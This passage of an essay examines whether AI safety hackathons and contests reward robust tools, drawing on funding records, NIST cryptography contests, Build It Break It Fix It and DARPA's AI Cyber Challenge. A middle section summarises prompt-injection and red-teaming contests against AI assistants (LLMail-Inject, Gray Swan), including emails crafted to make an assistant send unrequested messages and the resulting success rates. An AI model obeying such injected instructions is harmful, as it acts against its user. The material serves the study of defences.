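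Geodesic later helped sponsor another hackathon. Prince and Josh, two interns at the start-up builder Entrepreneurs First, gave a dozen teams just over 12 hours to build something that would help AI safety and could grow into a large business. As judges, they asked for live code instead of polished presentations, and they kept the event short partly to stop teams from over-preparing their demos. They had tried to reduce the problem that critics describe, but the requirement for a large business still ruled out useful tools that nobody would pay much for.

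A company can then join an accelerator, a programme that invests in young firms and advises them. Seldon Labs, which Kran also co-founded, runs one for AI security. According to its funding appeal, the companies in its first batch raised over $10 million and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a commenter asked what would have happened without the accelerator, Kran listed several contributions, including at least $565,000 in investment that he thought the companies would not otherwise have received. That is under 6% of the total raised, though he also credited Seldon with the success of one company's funding round.

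Seldon Lab advertised the second batch's April 2026 demonstration day with the same record of money raised and sales made. The sales are better evidence than the money because Anthropic's engineers can test a product before buying it, though a signed contract doesn't show how thoroughly they tested it.

Apart measures its own success mainly in people and papers. Its November 2025 figures are more than 5,000 participants, 485 project reports, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 people placed in jobs. In an earlier appeal for $954,800 to fund a year's work, it told donors that $100,000 would enable four peer-reviewed papers. These measures are sensible for an organisation that uses hackathons to find researchers, but they give it no particular reason to check whether a tool built at one of its events still works a year later.

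All these stories come from organisations that were raising money or promoting their work and naturally chose their successes. The stories show that teams can go from a hackathon to funding, but not how much the event contributed, because nobody has published what happened to similar teams that did slightly worse.

### The missing records

No public dataset seems to link how safety tools performed at an event, how much money they raised afterwards and how robust they proved to be. Howell's data cover event performance and later funding, but for ordinary companies. The deepfake contests provide data on performance and, for a few entries, partial data on robustness. Without all three, one can't tell whether event results lead funders to choose worse tools than they otherwise would.

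To build such a dataset, organisers would have to keep every entry's scores, including the losers', and a working copy of each tool. A year later, testers who didn't know the results would run both the stored copy and the current version on new material, and try to defeat them. The researchers would also record every later grant, investment and large sale, and ask the funders whether they had known about the contest. Organisers would need permission from the start, because a study would need to follow projects that might become companies, and their teams may want to keep them private. Apart Research kept two such projects private at their teams' request after a weekend event for AI safety start-ups.

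Repeating Howell's comparison would take many events. If 24% of near-losers raise money and a win adds nine percentage points, a simple comparison would need about 390 near-winners and 390 near-losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Apart's first 45 hackathons produced 485 reports in total, most of them far from the cutoff.

It would be much easier to find out whether event scores predict robustness. If the correlation between them is 0.3, testing about 85 tools would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A few medium-sized hackathons could supply that many tools if someone paid for the testing.

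### The case for small early bets

Funders can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that early grants are small and let them decide later whether to give more. If the tool turns out to be fragile, they lose a few thousand dollars. Apart takes the same approach to people, and calls letting participants go after each stage "a feature". By its own estimates, a hackathon place costs about $42, a place in the four-to-six-week programme that follows about $1,000, and a longer fellowship about $5,000.

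A funder can also learn things from a prototype that a proposal can't show, such as whether a detector actually works in two seconds. Even a short report gives reviewers something specific to question. At the start-up event, one reviewer asked how accurate a content-checking system was on existing data, and another asked whether an attacker could forge a proposed identity code for AI models. Neither could find out that weekend, but a later funder could withhold money until the team had an answer.

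The savings depend on what happens at the later stage. Suppose ten teams have prototypes, only one of which would prove robust, and fully developing a tool costs $500,000. A funder who picks at random will spend about $5 million per robust tool.

Now suppose the funder gives each team $10,000 and spends another $20,000 testing each prototype. The robust tool and one in ten of the fragile ones pass the test, so on average 1.9 tools go on to full development. Grants, tests and development together cost $1.25 million for one robust tool.

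If a second pitch replaces the test, it may cost almost nothing, but eight in ten of the fragile tools may pass it. On average, 8.2 tools then go forward, and getting the robust one costs about $4.2 million. A second stage saves little money if it repeats what the judges have already seen.

Deference has the same effect. If each funder has a 30% chance of mistaking a fragile tool for a sound one, two who judge independently will both make that mistake only 9% of the time. If the second follows the first, both will make it 30% of the time. Howell's results suggest that many investors take a contest win as proof of quality, which is partly deference of this kind.

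Later rounds also can't help a tool whose builders have given up. Howell found that in the contests that told companies how they ranked, negative feedback made founders about 13% more likely to abandon the venture. Quitting is often the right decision and saves founders years of wasted work, but it is a loss when judges have marked down a robust tool for looking dull.

Sometimes funders don't hold a later round. AISI announced that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Coefficient Giving closed its call for reasoning tools in February 2026 and is winding down the fund behind it. A team that planned to make its prototype robust with a second grant may instead have to seek investors with the prototype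 as it stands.

A funder that keeps supporting a tool after the demonstration still has to be willing to stop. AISI has a regular chance to stop because it pays most of its grants monthly in arrears, after teams report on agreed milestones. This helps most if one of the milestones is a test the tool could fail. An accelerator that has already invested in a company and is advertising it to others has much less reason to look for faults.

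The testing also needs funding. The Royal Agricultural Society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, and its tractor trials alone cost almost £5,000 in 1920. Brunt and colleagues cite the expense as a major reason the Society cut back its competitions.

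## Contest designs that reward robustness

Governments choose some encryption methods through public contests that last years, even longer than the Royal Agricultural Society's trials. Entrants publish their designs in full, and everyone else, including rival entrants, tries to break them. If competition itself makes winners fragile, these contests should produce fragile winners too. They should do better if the cause is short trials or scores that leave out attacks.

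### Two contests in cryptography

NIST, the US standards agency, ran the two best-known contests of this kind. The first chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced a cipher from the 1970s. The second sought methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic.

| Stage | AES | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
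| Call for designs | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Designs due | June 1998 | November 2017 |
| Candidates accepted | 15 | 69 |
| Shortlists | 5 in August 1999 | 26 in January 2019, 15 in July 2020 |
| Choice | October 2000 | Four in July 2022, a fifth in March 2025 |
| First standards | November 2001 | August 2024 |

Some AES candidates failed quickly. Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, at a conference in August 1998, and other cryptographers there found an attack on it before the conference ended. The five finalists faced another year of attacks before NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Robustness was not the only criterion. NIST judged that another finalist, Serpent, had a larger margin of safety, but Rijndael was generally faster.

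Two post-quantum candidates lasted much longer before failing. In February 2022, when Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key in about 53 hours on a laptop. NIST moved SIKE, a key-agreement method, into a further round on 5 July 2022. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

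Rainbow and SIKE, two candidates in NIST's post-quantum cryptography contest, had each withstood more than four years of public attack before they were broken. NIST took 28 months to choose AES after receiving the designs. At that pace, it would have ended the post-quantum contest in March 2020, when both candidates still looked sound. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a scaled-down version of SIKE, but the prize did not bring the SIKE attack any sooner. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers had thought relevant.

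NIST paid no prizes, but breaking a leading candidate makes a cryptographer well known, so many able people tried. Anyone could check a claimed attack by running it or following the mathematics. It was also nearly impossible to mislead an audience with a demonstration, because they couldn't tell text scrambled by a weak cipher from text scrambled by a strong one.

The AES and post-quantum contests took a great deal of expert labour. The designers of Twofish, an AES finalist, reported spending over a thousand hours attacking their own cipher. The post-quantum contest took almost eight years to produce its first standards, and employers or research grants paid for most of the work.

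A deepfake detector would be out of date long before such a contest ended. Detectors also have no clear point of failure, unlike ciphers, which fail if an attacker can recover the key. Every detector makes some mistakes, so organisers have to decide how many are too many.

A contest can also miss a whole class of failure, even after years of attacks on its entries. In its report on AES, NIST treated one common programming method as safe from attackers who measure how long encryption takes. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein used such timings to recover a key from a server running AES. The cipher itself was sound, but the contest had mostly examined designs rather than the programs people use to run them.

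### Build first, then break

Organisers can fit building, attack and repair into about six weeks. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest with three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first write a program to a set specification, and software scores it for correctness and speed. Other teams then get the source code and look for faults. Finally, the builders repair their programs, and if one repair fixes several reported faults, they lose points for only one.

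Builders lose the most points for security faults. If passing a required test earns 50 points, a builder loses 25 for an ordinary bug, 50 for a crash that corrupts memory, and 100 for a security hole. Attackers who find the same fault share the points for it, so they have a reason to look for faults that others will miss.

In 2015, 116 teams entered three of these contests and built either a tamper-proof log for an art gallery or a cash machine and its bank. Programs in C and C++ scored higher in the first phase, which largely tested speed, but attackers were more likely to find a security hole in them later. Errors in handling memory accounted for almost all of that difference in security. A contest that stopped after two weeks would therefore have rewarded a choice of language associated with weaker security. This is some of the clearest evidence that a short contest can favour a visible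 quality over robustness, though the teams chose their own languages and may have differed in other ways.

The contest needed fairly few staff. In spring 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. Software rejected 15,314 of them, and one full-time organiser and two part-time judges handled the rest. The main weakness is that attackers choose which programs to examine. As Ruef and colleagues acknowledge, some entries may get less scrutiny than others, so a program with no reported holes may have attracted little attention.

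Adding attacks to a contest doesn't guarantee sensible scoring. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs attacked one another's software while defending their own. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's simulation in which an entry that did nothing would have come third.

### Prizes for breaking AI assistants

Recent contests for AI systems mostly pay only the attackers, while the organisers or AI companies supply the defences. In LLMail-Inject, run by Microsoft and its partners, participants wrote emails meant to trick an AI assistant into sending a message its user had not asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 370,724 attempts between December 2024 and February 2025. Participants knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked, but could not see the assistant's replies.

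Fewer than 1% of those attempts succeeded, which makes the defences look stronger than they were. But in one scenario, where participants had to extract a profit forecast from another email and GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, 32% beat a second language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across all scenarios, successful teams made an average of 506 attempts before beating the judge, compared with 89 for the classifier.

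Microsoft then strengthened the defences and ran a second round from March to April 2025, with $6,000 in prizes. Nobody beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions and several other things at once, so they can't tell which change helped most. The combination also faced only five weeks of attempts, compared with four years for Rainbow.

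The defences' errors on ordinary email matter too. The organisers set each classifier to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. At 5%, someone who receives 100 harmless emails a day would get five false alarms a day, which is probably too many.

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules in 44 specified ways, and succeeded about 62,000 times. The organisers hid the models' names and awarded $171,800 to 161 people.

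The success rate was 1.47% against the most resistant model and 6.49% against the least resistant. If attempts succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would need about 200 tries for a 95% chance of beating the first model and about 45 for the second. Skilled participants did far better than these averages. The top five tied at 924 different breaks each and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is exactly 21 × 44, each of them had probably achieved all 44 violations on 21 of the models.

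*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, and these attacks succeeded against every tested assistant nearly 100% of the time. A new defence can therefore be tested against stronger attacks than its builders would have thought of. But a benchmark like this is a fixed list, so developers can train against it.

Gray Swan's later contest also required that the assistant's final reply not reveal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a steady pace until the three weeks were up, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

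*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. This suggests that the ranking did not just reflect which models people attacked hardest.

Build It, Break It, Fix It selected good builders as well as good attackers. LLMail-Inject and the Gray Swan contests selected only attackers, and Gray Swan offered its top ten fast-tracked job interviews. These contests measured existing defences much better than a fixed list of attacks could, but they gave no prizes for building stronger ones. Companies have to build better defences later, using the results. Gray Swan gives its sponsoring laboratories the attack data for this purpose and repeats the contest with new scenarios. *Beam Model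 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and uses the contest to test the company's own model.

### What happened to the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is a better test of whether anyone uses the winning tools. Entrants built programs that find and repair security faults in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven finalist teams. In the final, their programs ran for about 143 hours on real software in which the organisers had planted 63 faults.

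Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain the scoring. A working repair earned 3 to 6 points and proof that a fault existed earned 1 or 2, with fewer points for late answers. The organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs, so a repair that handled only its own team's example could fail. They also reduced a team's score on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. The published examples fit a multiplier of

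1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only about 6%. Software maintainers are less forgiving. The curl project closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. Even so, the penalty cost the team Theori second place, because it had submitted bursts of bad repairs on a few projects.

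Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then largely stopped scoring, perhaps because one huge project filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using fairly ordinary methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept running without breaking down. Several of them belong to Team Atlanta, but they worked from the organisers' records and also list their own system's failures. The long final rewarded one kind of robustness, since a demonstration of a few minutes would have hidden most of these breakdowns.

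DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the programs found 54 of the planted faults and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them, though Zhang and colleagues count 25 found and 12 repaired. Repairs still needed human review because about one in six of those submitted by Team Atlanta and one in five of those submitted by Trail of Bits were wrong.

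All seven teams released their programs for anyone to use. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The programs depended on cloud computers that the organisers had shut down after the final, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20. Chin and colleagues are promoting their own solution to this problem, and their description is a little harsh. Three teams had published stand-alone versions, and a fourth had written instructions for running its program locally.

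Their solution is a common framework that runs such programs on one machine. Moving the three main parts of Team Atlanta's program into it took about eight person-days, not counting the time spent building the framework. The program then found ten previously unknown faults in eight open-source projects. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed a fourth and not yet responded to the other six. This is real but modest use after a contest that awarded $22.5 million in its semifinal and final.

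The organisers had set aside another $1.4 million, about 6% of the combined prize money, for putting the technology into real software. CyberScoop reports that teams had to demonstrate deployment to receive it. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* attributes slow adoption partly to a lack of long-term maintenance. In April 2026 it announced that the Open Source Security Foundation had accepted the new framework as a sandbox project, which brings mentoring and community support.

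The teams' programs may also become outdated before many maintainers adopt them. Zhang and colleagues note that by early 2026 general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview were already very good at finding and fixing faults. The contest's methods could still help check those models' work.

### Which remedy fits which failure

Each of these designs deals with a particular failure, and organisers can combine them.

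| Failure | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails on unfamiliar material | Test on sources that entrants have never seen | Organisers must guess what future material will be like |
| Most flags are wrong because fakes are rare | Set a very low false positive rate and test on many genuine items | Users may meet harder genuine items |
| Attackers adapt to the tool | Pay people to attack finished entries | Attackers may need more time or a new idea |
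| The tool goes out of date | Hold back part of the prize for a later retest | Teams must wait for money, and may break up |
| Nobody uses the winner | Pay for working use in real settings | Users may not notice what the tool misses |

The easiest remedy is to test tools on unseen data, as the NTIRE deepfake contest did with its private set. To account for prevalence, organisers also need large numbers of genuine items. Checking for a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine items, ten times as many as for 1%.

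Without direction, paid attackers will mostly attack popular entries. Organisers can assign attackers to entries or pay more for difficult targets. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes bonus points for beating levels that few other teams had beaten. If organisers then rank defences by their worst result instead of their average, a single good attack can determine a defence's rank.

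The earlier model of divided effort gives some idea of what a delayed prize could achieve. There, a team that leans towards visible work by *d* scores *a* + *d* on the day and has a robustness of *a* − *d*. If a later retest of robustness has weight *w*, the final score is

(1 − *w*)(*a* + *d*) + *w*(*a* − *d*) = *a* + (1 − 2*w*)*d*

When *w* is one half, *d* drops out, and teams gain nothing by favouring visible work. In the example where score and robustness correlated at −0.2, the combined score would correlate with robustness at about 0.63. A real retest would give a lower correlation, because it would measure robustness imperfectly.

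Organisers also have to decide whether to retest a stored copy of each tool, which shows how well the original method lasts, or an updated version, which shows whether the team is maintaining it. A newsroom cares mostly about the updated version, but retesting that version could let a team with more money win through maintenance alone.

Payment on use is the only one of the five designs that directly rewards the dull work of installation, which the AI Cyber Challenge showed can be the main obstacle. It works best when users can see failures. A maintainer can tell whether a repaired program still runs, but a deepfake detector's misses often go unnoticed, so organisers should pay for a detector only if it also passes a test with known answers.

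### Can small teams afford it?

Longer and harder contests may exclude students, volunteers and small companies, who are often the people organisers most want to find. Small teams have still done well in several of these contests. Rijndael's two designers beat teams from IBM and RSA Laboratories. One person won LLMail-Inject's top prize, solving 36 of its 40 levels. In the AI Cyber Challenge, Trail of Bits, a small business, came second. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest finalists, came fourth with a program for which AI wrote more than 90% of the code.

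These successes are inconclusive because teams that couldn't afford to enter left no results. The AI Cyber Challenge gave each finalist $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 in language model credits on top of the $2 million. Few safety contests could offer similar support. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the 161 prizewinners received an average of about $1,070 for up to a month's work, and most participants received nothing.

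Organisers pay for unseen data, attackers and large sets of genuine items, so these remedies leave a student team with nothing more to do once it submits its detector at the end of the weekend. Delaying prizes or paying teams when their tools are used is harder on small teams, who may need the money at once and have jobs or exams to return to.

Paying prizes in stages would help contests reward robustness. A hackathon could give its five best teams a modest stipend on the day, test their detectors over the following months, and then award the largest prize to whichever works best on new material. A team that couldn't continue would keep its stipend, and the organisers could still test the copy of its detector that it left behind.
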